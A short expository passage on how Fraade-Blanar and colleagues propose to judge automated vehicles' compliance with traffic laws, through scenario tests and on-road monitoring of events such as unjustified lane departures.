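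Fraade-Blanar and colleagues consider human rates of traffic violations too lenient a benchmark, but they warn that demanding a perfect record on hard-coded rules would ignore emergencies and instructions from police officers. California's regulations already require automated vehicles to obey the vehicle code except when breaking it is necessary for safety. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues suggest testing whether a vehicle can follow the rules in set scenarios, then monitoring it on the road to check that chosen events occur at acceptably low rates. For lane keeping, an evaluator could count only the times a vehicle left its lane with nothing in the way, which would exclude going around a parked van.
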